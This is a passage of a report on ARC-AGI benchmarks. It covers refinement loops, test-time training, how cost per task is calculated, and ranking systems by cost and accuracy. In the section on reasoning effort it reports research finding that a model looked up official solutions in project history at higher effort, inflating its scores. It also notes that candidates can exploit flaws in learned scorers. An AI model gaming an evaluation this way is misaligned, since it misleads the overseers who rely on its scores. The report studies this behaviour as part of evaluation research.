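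ARC Prize concluded that performance on novel tasks improves with computation, at least up to this level, but two points cannot establish the shape of the curve. Even the larger run failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find straightforward. The results do not show whether o3 never found the answers to these tasks or found them and submitted something else. Chollet also argued that no amount of extra computation would have got o3's results from GPT-4. In terms of the formula, sampling multiplies a model's existing chance of success, and GPT-4's chance on most of these puzzles was close to zero.

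### Refinement loops

A refinement loop, unlike independent sampling, uses the errors in one attempt to guide the next. This requires some feedback before the final answer. Grid puzzles provide it in the demonstration pairs, whose correct outputs are known. If the solver writes its rule as a computer program, it can run the program on the demonstration inputs and check which cells are wrong.

Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), a blog post from an AI company, describes one such loop in detail:

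1. The loop starts with a program that returns the input grid unchanged.
2. It picks an earlier program, favouring those with high scores, and gives it to a language model along with the puzzle and a picture of the program's errors. A quarter of the time it picks three programs and asks the model to combine them.
3. The model describes a rule in words and then writes it as a Python program. Some prompts ask for a small correction and others for a complete rethink.
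4. The loop runs the new program on all the inputs. If at least one output has changed, it scores the program and keeps it.
5. It repeats this up to 16 times, stopping early once two programs score well enough, and submits the two best distinct answers.

The best-known loop on ARC-AGI-2 came from Poetiq in late 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31, a 38-fold increase. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) built a low-cost system using DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode switched off. Five copies of the model looked for patterns, then another stage turned their notes into programs and tested them.

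| Loop | Model | Benchmark | Model alone | With loop | Cost per task with loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetiq | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, verified by ARC Prize | 31% | 54% | $31 |
| Imbue | Kimi K2.5 | ARC-AGI-2, public | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 |
| Imbue | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2, public | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 |
| Imbue | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, public | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 |
| Moghe and Chin | DeepSeek V3.2 | ARC-AGI-1, public | 15.5% | 67.25% | $0.62 |

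Imbue attributes the small gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro to saturation, since the model had little room to improve. Measured by the share of failures removed, however, the loop helped the strongest model most. It removed 59% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures, compared with 42% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 25% of Kimi K2.5's. This fits the view in *ARC Prize 2025* that a loop still needs a base model with enough knowledge of the domain.

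It is less clear that the gains come from correcting errors. When Moghe and Chin removed the feedback on failed demonstrations from the simpler version of their system, its score fell by only 0.75 points. Removing a scratchpad in which the model could reason between steps lowered the score by 5.75 points. Choosing programs by their results on the demonstrations achieved about 95% of what a perfect choice among the candidates would have. Most of the system's failures occurred because none of its candidates was right. Moghe and Chin therefore let it go back and look for new patterns whenever its current idea was failing, which added nearly ten points. In that system, at least, the loop helped mainly by getting the model away from bad ideas.

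Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* that the usual feedback, a list of wrong cells, is too coarse because it shows that a rule has failed but not which part of it. Their system writes rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, and records how each conclusion follows from smaller ones. The model then finds the steps in this record that look faulty and rewrites them. On the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the method scored 56.67% with Gemini 3 Flash and 98.33%, or 118 of 120 tasks, with GPT-5.5 at its extra-high effort setting. In the team's own tests, most of the gain came from the detailed record. However, Imbue reached 61.4% with Gemini 3 Flash and ordinary feedback, so a comparison of whole systems does not show a clear advantage for the method.

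In every loop of this kind, a program can pass all the demonstrations and still be wrong. In the two-by-two puzzle near the beginning of this report, for example, a program that fills the grid with whatever colour it finds in the left-hand column reproduces both demonstrations but fails the test, where the coloured cell is on the right. Imbue gives a case from ARC-AGI-2 in which every demonstration has a red dividing line, while one test input has a yellow line and another a green one. To favour rules that carry over to new inputs, Imbue's scoring gives 90% of the weight to the demonstrations, 7% to another model's rating of whether the program suits the test inputs, and 3% to simplicity.

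More computation does not fix this weakness. Suppose a solver writes the right program for a hard puzzle once in 1,000 attempts, and a wrong program that fits the demonstrations four times in 1,000. With more attempts, it is more likely to find a program that fits, but four-fifths of the programs that fit will still be wrong. Hariri and colleagues describe a related problem with learned scoring models. As the number of candidates grows, the highest-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be one that exploits a flaw in the scoring.

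### Training on the puzzle itself

The remaining method, test-time training, changes the network's weights for each puzzle. The solver takes the puzzle's demonstration pairs, typically adds variants by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and trains the network on them until it reproduces the known outputs. The solver then runs the adjusted network on the test input. The adjusted weights take the place of the Python program because they encode how to solve that puzzle.

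Test-time training needs access to a model's weights, so customers of closed commercial models can't use it, but it suits the offline competition. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest with a score of 24%, combined it with a fine-tuned model that NVIDIA describes as a 4B variant, meaning about four billion weights. *ARC Prize 2025* puts NVARC's computing cost at $0.20 per task, excluding the team's earlier training on synthetic puzzles.

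CompressARC, the tiny network that starts from random values, has no such hidden cost. It has 76,000 weights and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. It is trained to find the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that a rule states several examples compactly. Comparing its 20% score on ARC-AGI-1 with the other systems' scores gives an idea of how much they gain from what they learned beforehand.

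The Tiny Recursive Model, with seven million weights, improves its answer in up to 16 rounds and scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Moghe and Chin cite a later analysis which found that a single round achieved about 94% of the final accuracy, and that running 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added around ten points.

### When more computation lowers the score

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, software and benchmark, and found that higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The benchmarks covered coding, web navigation, science and customer service, so the result does not transfer directly to grid puzzles. For the Anthropic models, "high" effort was only 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is few by current standards.

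Newer models seem to make better use of the effort setting. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points. The exception, Kimi K3.1 Pro, lost 3.7 points. On one group of tasks, which required noticing a problem nobody had assigned, Kimi wrote 26% more at high effort but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. It read less of the shared workspace and so missed more problems.

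Some drops in score at higher effort are due to chance. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved. Each task ran only once per setting, and in repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses occurred about as often as chance would predict.

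Other reversals occur because the model fails to return a usable answer. ARC Prize found that the released o3 and o4-mini frequently returned no answer on ARC-AGI at high effort. When Yang and colleagues had a model choose among its own programs, the average score fell 8.6 points below that of a single attempt, largely because the model often failed to return a usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases raised the score to 3.6 points above that of a single attempt, at no extra cost.

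Revision can also make right answers wrong. According to Yang and colleagues, if revision corrects a fraction r of wrong answers and spoils a fraction d of right ones, it helps only while accuracy is below r ÷ (r + d). A model that corrects 20% and spoils 10% therefore loses accuracy by revising if it starts above 67%. On a test of multi-step work in apps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 49% to 34% when it reviewed its progress after every two steps.

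A score that rises with effort can also be misleading. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official solution in the project history on 16% of software tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%.

Even when higher effort does no harm, much of it is spent on tasks that don't need it. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Models could not reliably choose the right setting from the task description. Starting at the lowest effort and moving up only after a failed check solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest, and it cost less for most of the commercial models. This strategy needs a check that can be run before submission. On grid puzzles, a solver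 that writes its rule as a program can test it on the demonstration pairs, although this check is imperfect.

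## How cost per task is calculated

Most of the cost shown on a leaderboard is the charge for the tokens a model writes. Calculating this charge requires a price for every token. Months after the o3-preview run had ended, ARC Prize changed the price it assumed for the model, and the reported cost rose tenfold.

### The formula

To find a commercial model's cost per task, the tester adds up the charges for the whole run, including every attempt, and divides by the number of tasks:

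cost per task = (new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price) ÷ number of tasks

New input is text the company's servers process from scratch, such as a puzzle and its instructions. Cached input is text they processed recently and kept, which is cheaper to reuse. Output includes the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra in 2026 at $10 per million tokens of new input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. Text that goes into the cache for later use costs $12.50 the first time instead of $10. The table applies these prices to an invented puzzle that Astra attempts twice:

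| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt: puzzle, stored in the cache | 6,000 | $12.50 | $0.075 |
| First attempt: reasoning and answer | 20,000 | $50 | $1.000 |
| Second attempt: puzzle, read from the cache | 6,000 | $1 | $0.006 |
| Second attempt: reasoning and answer | 30,000 | $50 | $1.500 |
| Total | 62,000 | | $2.581 |

A run of 120 such tasks would cost about $310. Output accounts for 97% of that, so caching makes little difference on grid puzzles. The formula in *Cost Tracking*, software documentation from Stanford's Hazy Research group, includes only input and output. Caching matters more in a long game, where a model may reread much of the same history at every move.

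OpenAI also charges half as much for batched work and twice as much for its fast mode, so the puzzle in the table could cost $1.29 or $5.16. ARC Prize's testing policy specifies publicly available retail rates, but no particular tier. The example settings in ARC Prize's *arc-agi-benchmarking* (2024), the code for its grid tests, record a date beside the prices, so a reader can trace an old figure to the price list of the time.

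Price per token is a poor guide to cost per task, because models differ in how much they write. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 have the same standard prices for new input and output. Yet Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 on the company's general index at about 40% of the cost per task. A model with cheaper tokens can even cost more per task. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that on a coding test, Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort averaged $12.82 per task, although its tokens cost half as much as those of Fable 5.2, which averaged $6.72 at high effort for nearly the same score.

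### What the figure includes and leaves out

Customers pay for a lot of output that they never see. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the company hides the reasoning tokens, so customers have to trust its count of them. In an example from the forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a model reasons for 3,000 tokens and replies in 300. At Astra's price that comes to 16.5 cents, of which 1.5 cents is for the visible reply.

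Cost per task also covers the tasks a model gets wrong. If a model cannot return answers for every task, ARC Prize marks the missing ones as incorrect. Dividing cost per task by the share of tasks solved gives the cost per correct answer. For example, ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports a score of 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.04 per task, which is about $0.065 per correct answer. At a score of 2%, the cost per correct answer would be 50 times the published cost per task.

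The published figure covers one run, since ARC Prize does not average over several. It excludes whatever a developer spent on earlier trials, as well as runs that could not be finished because of repeated timeouts, which ARC Prize says are more common at higher effort.

Retail prices may include a profit or a subsidy, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Prices can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI lists the $4 and $20 rates for GPT-5.6 Sol as promotional and promises them only until 21 November 2026. When the developer of an open model doesn't sell access to it, ARC Prize uses another public provider, and the cost depends on that provider's prices.

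Competition entries have no retail price per token, so their cost is that of the computer time. *ARC Prize 2025*, for example, gives 20 cents per task for NVARC. The cost per task still depends on how many tasks are counted. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the competition budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or 42 cents each, but dividing the same budget by all 240 tasks of the 2025 contest gives 21 cents.

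The largest expenses left out of cost per task are training and the salaries of the people who built the solver. ARC Prize's policy for outside submissions limits running costs to $10,000, but not what anyone spends on training the models beforehand. If a team spends $100,000 on training and salaries, that adds 10 cents per task when spread over a million tasks, but $417 when spread over 240 competition puzzles. Leaving these costs out is therefore reasonable for a general model with millions of users, but much less so for a program that exists only to solve ARC-AGI.

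### The cost of o3-preview

The larger of o3-preview's two test runs, with 1,024 samples per task, has had at least four published costs. On the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 it used 5.7 billion tokens, or 57 million per task. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* quotes an estimate that this is about 43 million words, nearly as many as the Encyclopaedia Britannica. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so the estimates relied on the prices of other models. Applying three of OpenAI's output prices to the 5.7 billion tokens comes close to the three best-known figures:

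| Date of estimate | Price used, per million tokens | Calculated cost per task | Reported cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 (o1) | $3,420 | About $3,000 |
| March 2025 | $600 (o1-pro) | $34,200 | About $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 (o3-pro) | $4,560 | $4,560 |

In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that the smaller run cost $6,677 for the 400 public tasks, almost exactly what 111 million tokens would cost at o1's price. It did not publish a cost for the larger run and said only that it used about 172 times as much compute. Willison multiplied the two numbers and got $1,148,444, or about $2,900 per task, which is where the figure of roughly $3,000 comes from.

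ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price in March 2025, which raised every estimate tenfold. Mike Knoop said in a TechCrunch article, republished by BusinessGhana as *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, that o1-pro was a closer comparison because of the amount of test-time compute used, though still only a proxy. But o3-preview's token count already included all 1,024 samples. If o1-pro's price per token was high because it covered extra computation not counted in the billed tokens, applying that price to o3-preview may have counted some computation twice.

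The current figure of $4,560 dates from December 2025, when ARC Prize adopted o3-pro's price. ARC Prize seems to have missed one row of its table, where the smaller run on the public tasks is still listed at the o1-pro estimate of $66,772, or $167 per task. At o3-pro's price, it would be $8,880, or $22 per task. As a result, the larger run looks only 11 times as expensive as the smaller one on the public tasks, compared with 170 times on the semi-private tasks.

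Chollet and colleagues estimate a cost of $20,000 per task, or about $350 per million tokens, which does not match the price of any of these models. Their $200 estimate for the smaller run does match o1-pro's price, so they probably used the same price for the $20,000 estimate and rounded the result.

Even $4,560 could be far too high. o3-pro costs ten times as much per token as the ordinary o3, so the worry about double counting applies to its price too. At the ordinary o3's current price of $8, the run would have cost $456 per task. But OpenAI told ARC Prize that the o3 it released was not the model ARC Prize had tested, so this estimate also relies on a different model's price. OpenAI's own cost for the run is not public.

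### Tokens, operations, energy and time

The price changes did not affect the number of tokens in the run. Tokens are therefore a better unit than dollars for comparing one model at two effort settings or two dates, but a poor unit for comparing different models, because a large model uses more computing per token than a small one. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* describes tests in which OpenAI's o1 produced more than 44 million tokens on seven benchmarks and GPT-4o produced about 5.5 million, a ratio of eight to one. At OpenAI's listed output prices, the ratio in dollars would be 48 to one.

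Counting arithmetic operations accounts for the size of the model. A common approximation is two operations per weight for each token, so a model with four billion weights needs about eight billion operations per token. The count does not depend on prices or on who owns the hardware, so it suits comparisons of research methods that use open models. Outsiders cannot calculate it for most closed models because the companies do not publish the number of weights, but they can sometimes learn a ratio, such as the 172 to one for o3-preview.

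Energy is the natural measure for a physical comparison between machines and brains. Researchers can measure it when a system runs on their own computer, as CompressARC does. If the graphics card draws 300 watts, CompressARC's 20 minutes per puzzle use 100 watt-hours, or 2 cents of electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. A brain running at 20 watts for the 30 seconds an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes would use about 0.17 watt-hours, roughly 600 times less. Customers of a cloud service can't measure the energy it uses, so the same calculation for GPT-6 Astra would need figures from OpenAI.

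Elapsed time matters to someone waiting for an answer, but it can greatly understate the computing used. The larger o3-preview run took 13.8 minutes per semi-private task, about 11 times as long as the smaller one, but used about 170 times as many tokens. It averaged nearly 70,000 tokens per second, so OpenAI must have run many samples in parallel. Customers can also pay for faster answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as quick at twice the price per token.

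Dollars are still the only one of these units available for nearly every system on the leaderboard and for people. They are useful to a buyer choosing between systems today, but less useful for judging how efficiently a system reasons, because a price cut makes a system look more efficient even if the system itself has not changed.

### What people cost

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize puts the human cost at $17 per task. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per solved task. The foundation says it set the pay to get people to turn up, and only 70% of those who registered did. It thinks people could do the work for $2 to $5 per task. That range is plausible, because the attendance fee comes to $1.28 to $1.67 per minute, or $3.45 to $4.50 for the average 2.7 minutes on a task.

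The published $17 may not be directly comparable with an AI system's cost per task, because it looks closer to a cost per solved task, whereas an AI system's figure is averaged over all attempts, including failures. With a mid-range fee, an average session of 26 test inputs would cost about $213, or $8 per input attempted. At a 62% success rate, that is $13 per input solved. Nearly a third of tasks had more than one test input, so both figures would be somewhat higher per task.

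ARC Prize's launch table lists a cost of $17 per task for both the average participant, who scored 60%, and the human panel, which scored 100%. That figure can only be right for the average participant, because ARC Prize paid everyone on the panel rather than one person per task.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize divides a $115 fee by about nine games per session to get $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. Other data from the foundation suggest a higher number:

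- ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the typical fee as about $130, which makes $14.44 per game.
- *ARC-AGI-3* counts 2,893 attempts by 486 participants, or about six each. With one session per person, a $115 fee comes to about $19 per attempt. That count leaves out very short plays and some sessions in which people made little effort.
- On the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. At nine games per session, the cost including bonuses is $35 per completed game with the lower fee and $39 with the higher one.

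These payments are a fair measure of what it cost one organisation to have members of the public try the puzzles in person in San Francisco, but they do not establish a general price for abstract reasoning. Chollet said in a forum comment that a large fraction of the ARC-AGI-3 testers were unemployed or under-employed, so specialists might have cost more. Remote testing might have cost less, because nobody would have had to travel.

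ARC Prize's other figure for ARC-AGI-3 is 0.067 cents per game, which covers only the energy the brain uses. It assumes 20 watts for 90 minutes, electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour and nine games per session. The foundation calls energy a closer proxy for comparison with AI, but that holds only if the machine's figure is also limited to measured electricity use. The leaderboard shows retail prices, which also cover chips, buildings, staff and any profit, so comparing them with brain energy makes the machine look far less efficient than a like-for-like comparison would. Human pay is a better reference for those prices.

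### The $10,000 limit

ARC Prize's rules still limit the cost of a run to $10,000, but the organization no longer follows that limit for ARC-AGI-3. In September 2026, the leaderboard page had a note that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. Under the November version of the testing policy, no semi-private run can cost more than that. In the same policy, ARC Prize cites the GPT-6 Astra results as an example of its published work. All 12 of Astra's semi-private runs exceeded the limit, costing from $17,332 to $49,791.

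By June, Opus 4.8 had already exceeded the $10,000 limit on the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize acknowledged this in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and promised a hard maximum per game in future. It had also changed the standard prompt but did not retest six earlier models, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. The cost of testing therefore affects which scores can be compared, as well as which scores exist. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model on any level once it has made five times as many moves as the median person.

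The $10,000 limit applies to a whole run, so the amount allowed per task differs by benchmark: $100 on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, $83 on the 120 of ARC-AGI-2 and $182 on the 55 games of ARC-AGI-3. Whether a run qualifies also depends on the assumed price per token. The smaller o3-preview run on the semi-private tasks qualified in December 2024, when its 33.5 million tokens would have cost about $2,000 at o1's price. The same tokens cost about $20,000 at o1-pro's price, which is over the limit, and $2,680 at o3-pro's, which is under it.

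## How rankings change when cost counts

Ranking AI systems by accuracy alone gives a single order. When cost also counts, the order depends on how much an extra correct answer is worth, and people who use the systems for different purposes will disagree about that. Some systems are both less accurate and more expensive than another system, so they rank below it however much a correct answer is worth.

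### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One system dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as cheap, and better on at least one of the two. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier. On a chart with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, they make up the upper-left edge.

The December 2025 results on ARC-AGI-2 are long out of date but make a convenient example. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Poetiq's refinement loop, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, come from ARC Prize's review of that year's competition (ARC Prize, 2025). The figures for Gemini 3 Deep Think come from *August 2026* (Green Flag Digital, 2026), in which a marketing agency copies successive versions of ARC Prize's leaderboard.

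| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Poetiq | 54% | $30 |

Poetiq dominates Deep Think because it solved more tasks for about two-fifths of the cost. Deep Think's cost was a provisional estimate, but the true cost would have to be more than 60% lower for Deep Think to reach the frontier. The other three systems are on the frontier because each step up in accuracy costs more. Sources differ slightly on the costs, with $30 to $31 for Poetiq and $2.20 or $2.40 for Opus 4.5, but the differences don't change any of the orders below.

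Kapoor and colleagues found that, on average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier in their nine benchmarks of practical work. The most expensive model was on it for only one benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven, and GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort were on it for four each, although the costs of these three models differ by a factor of about ten.

Rankings also depend on whether usage is measured in tokens or dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens, but for only one when they counted dollars. Counting tokens favours models that produce few tokens at a high price each.

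### Five rules for ordering systems

The frontier does not rank the systems on it. There are at least five reasonable ways to do that, and on the December 2025 results they produce three different winners:

| Rule | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Poetiq | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 31% | 37.6% | 54% | Poetiq |
| Highest accuracy for at most $10 per task | 31% | 37.6% | Over budget | Opus 4.5 |
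| Lowest cost to reach 50% | Not reached | Not reached | $30 | Poetiq |
| Lowest cost per solved task | $2.61 | $5.85 | $55.56 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Highest net value, at $100 per correct answer | $30.19 | $35.40 | $24.00 | Opus 4.5 |

Ranking by accuracy alone would put Poetiq first even if it cost $30,000 per task.

A budget prevents that, but the winner then depends on where the budget is set. Gemini 3 Pro wins at $1 per task, Opus 4.5 at $10 and Poetiq at $50. A system that goes one cent over the limit is excluded. ARC Prize uses this rule in its competitions. Its public leaderboard applies a looser version, a $10,000 limit per run, so the top ARC-AGI-2 score there is the best score within a generous budget.

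The threshold rule fixes a minimum accuracy and compares the costs of the systems that reach it. It suits a buyer who needs a certain accuracy and gains nothing from exceeding it. The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of budget. Gemini 3 Pro is the cheapest system to reach 30%, Opus 4.5 is the cheapest to reach 35%, and only Poetiq reaches 50%.

Cost per solved task, which is the cost per task divided by the accuracy, needs no such choice. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) builds an economic framework on the same idea, the expected cost of a correct solution. Poetiq costs more than nine times as much per solved task as Opus 4.5. This measure suits someone who has an endless supply of interchangeable puzzles and wants to solve as many as possible for the money. It doesn't suit someone who needs a particular puzzle solved, because the lower cost of Opus 4.5 doesn't help if it can't solve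 that puzzle.

Cost per solved task is misleading at very low scores. In an earlier comparison by ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.93 per task, or about $22 per solved task. Grok 3 Mini at low effort scored 0.4% at $0.013 per task, or $3.25 per solved task. Grok 3 Mini looks almost seven times as economical, but 0.4% of 120 tasks is about half a task.

The net-value rule asks for the missing piece of information directly. If a correct answer is worth V dollars and a wrong one nothing, then

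net value per task = V × accuracy − cost per task

Two systems are equally good when the value of the extra correct answers equals the extra cost. For Opus 4.5 and Poetiq, this happens at

V = ($30 − $2.20) ÷ (0.54 − 0.376) ≈ $170

On 1,000 tasks, Poetiq would solve 164 more than Opus 4.5 and cost $27,800 more, or about $170 for each extra solution. Poetiq is therefore the better choice only if an extra solution is worth more than about $170. Switching from Gemini 3 Pro to Opus 4.5 would cost about $21 for each extra solution.

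Cost per solved task is the value of V at which running a system breaks even. For Poetiq this is $55.56, but Opus 4.5 yields a larger surplus until V reaches $170. Anyone who looked only at Poetiq's cost per solved task would therefore switch to it much too early.

Wrong answers often do harm. If each one costs L dollars, the formula becomes (V + L) × accuracy − L − cost per task. The same break-even figure then applies to V + L instead of V, so a correct answer worth $70 would justify using Poetiq if a wrong one did $100 of damage.

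Solved grid puzzles have no practical use, so V has no natural value here. One reference point is what a person would charge, since no one needs to pay a machine more than that for the same answer. ARC Prize's figure for people is $17 per task, though it is closer to a cost per solved task. This is a tenth of Poetiq's break-even value. If a correct answer were worth $17, Poetiq would lose about $21 on each task, and Gemini 3 Pro would narrowly beat Opus 4.5.

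### Mixing and chaining two systems

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that a buyer can choose between two systems at random for each task and get an average cost and accuracy anywhere on the straight line between them. Sending half the tasks to Opus 4.5 and half to Poetiq would solve an expected 45.8% at $16.10 per task. Reaching 50% would require sending about 76% of the tasks to Poetiq, at an average of $23.22 per task.

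Random mixing is rarely the best way to use two systems, but it sets a stricter standard than dominance. A system can be on the Pareto frontier and still fall below the line between two others. The version of the leaderboard that Green Flag Digital copied on 6 January 2026 has an example:

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (high) | 33.6% | $0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 43.3% | $1.39 |
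| GPT-5.2 (extra-high) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (high) | 54.2% | $15.72 |

No single system on that list dominates GPT-5.2 at high effort. But a buyer who sent 69% of the tasks to GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort and the rest to Gemini 3 Flash would pay the same average of $1.39 per task and expect to solve 47%. A buyer who cares only about average cost and accuracy therefore has no reason to use the high setting.

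The same list shows how quickly a frontier can move. GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort dominated Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2 Pro dominated Poetiq, so neither system in the December example was still on the frontier a month later.

Chaining is usually better than mixing. The buyer tries the cheap system on every task and sends only the failures to the expensive one. Suppose that a perfect check could identify Opus 4.5's correct answers. Opus 4.5 would fail 62.4% of the tasks, and Poetiq would then attempt those, so the average cost would be

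$2.20 + 0.624 × $30 = $20.92

A chain of Opus 4.5 and Poetiq would solve at least 54% of tasks, which is Poetiq's accuracy, and more if Opus 4.5 solved any that Poetiq could not. The chain would dominate Poetiq alone. A random mix of the two costing $20.92 would solve only 48.6%.

Real checks accept some wrong answers. If the check accepted a quarter of Opus 4.5's wrong answers, fewer tasks would go to Poetiq and the cost would fall to $16.24. Accuracy would also fall, because some tasks Poetiq could have solved would not be sent to it. If Poetiq could solve everything Opus 4.5 could, and its extra solutions were spread evenly over Opus 4.5's failures, the chain would solve 49.9% of tasks, still four points more than a random mix at the same cost.

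Chaining requires a cheap check before submission, such as testing a program on the demonstration pairs. Without one, the buyer can only mix systems or guess from the task which one to use.

### How much of a ranking is chance

All these calculations treat the scores as exact. But a test with 120 tasks is a small sample of the puzzles its designers could have written, and a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If a system's true success rate on such puzzles is p, and it attempts n of them once each, the standard error of its score is

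√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 120 tasks, the standard error of a score is about 4.6 percentage points near 50% and 2.7 points near 90%. In roughly 95% of samples, the score falls within two standard errors of the true rate. A system that would solve half of all such puzzles could therefore score 42% or 58% by chance.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If the scores for Opus 4.5 and Poetiq are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 6.3 points and the 95% range is about 4 to 29 points. Poetiq was therefore very probably more accurate, but the break-even value of $170 could be anywhere from roughly $100 to $700. The ranking by cost per solved task is much more certain, because this amount of noise is far too small to explain a ninefold gap.

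Treating the scores as independent somewhat overstates the uncertainty, since both systems attempted the same tasks and a hard set would lower both scores. With task-by-task results, it is better to count only the tasks that one system solved and the other failed. ARC Prize lists which public ARC-AGI-2 tasks Claude Opus 5 solved at each effort setting. The model failed six at max effort and 11 at high effort. It solved eight tasks at max effort that it failed at high effort, and failed three that it solved at high effort. A fair coin tossed once for each of these 11 tasks would give a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time, so these results alone are weak evidence that the max setting is better.

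*AI Agents That Matter* ran each system five times on the 164 problems of HumanEval, a programming test, and reported 95% error bars for both accuracy and cost. Averaging five runs reduces the effect of chance in a model's answers, but a benchmark needs more tasks to reduce the effect of chance in which problems were selected.

Luck also tends to inflate the top score. If ten systems each had a true accuracy of 50% on such puzzles and their errors were independent, the highest of their ten scores would average about 57%. The effect is smaller on a real leaderboard because the systems face the same tasks, but the leader is still more likely to have been lucky than unlucky. The Pareto frontier has the same bias because it takes the best score at each cost.

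A system's cost per task usually varies less than the difference in cost between systems, so cost can distinguish systems when accuracy can't. In Green Flag Digital's table from April 2026, GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 85.0% for $1.87 per task, and GPT-5.5 Pro at high effort scored 84.6% for $10.51. The difference in accuracy amounts to half a task, which is too small to show which is better. The Pro version cost more than five times as much, so a buyer would need some reason other than accuracy to choose it.

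### Reversals in 2026

The ARC-AGI-2 results from August 2026 contain a sharper version of the December reversal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% at $5.45 per task, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 84.6% at $0.25. Fable 5 is ahead on accuracy, but each of its solved tasks cost $6.11, compared with 30 cents for Gemini. The break-even value between them is

($5.45 − $0.25) ÷ (0.892 − 0.846) ≈ $113

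DeepSeek V4 Flash was cheaper still. ARC Prize lists it at 61.4% for $0.04 per task. With all three systems available, the net-value rule gives this order:

| Value of a correct answer | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 7 cents | None of them |
| 7 cents to 91 cents | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| 91 cents to $113 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| More than $113 | Claude Fable 5 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash is the best of the three over a very wide range of values, which includes every estimate of what a person costs. The upper limit of that range is uncertain because Fable 5's 4.6-point lead over Gemini is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference. The true break-even value could be as low as $40, or Fable 5 might be no more accurate than Gemini. With a perfect check, sending only Gemini's failures to Fable 5 would match or beat Fable 5's score for about $1.09 per task.

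Only these three of the seven systems with a listed cost in Green Flag Digital's August table are on the frontier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 61.3% at $0.60, 15 times the cost of V4 Flash for nearly the same score. The table gives no cost for the two highest scorers, GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 90.4%. If either cost less than $5.45 per task, it would beat Fable 5 on both score and cost.

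Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. If it kept to the competition budget, it cost at most 42 cents per task, less than a tenth of Fable 5's cost. The two systems were scored on different sets of tasks, though the sets are similarly difficult for people. More importantly, the winner was built for these puzzles, while Fable 5 can also write software and answer medical questions. The winner's cost per task also leaves out the work of building it.

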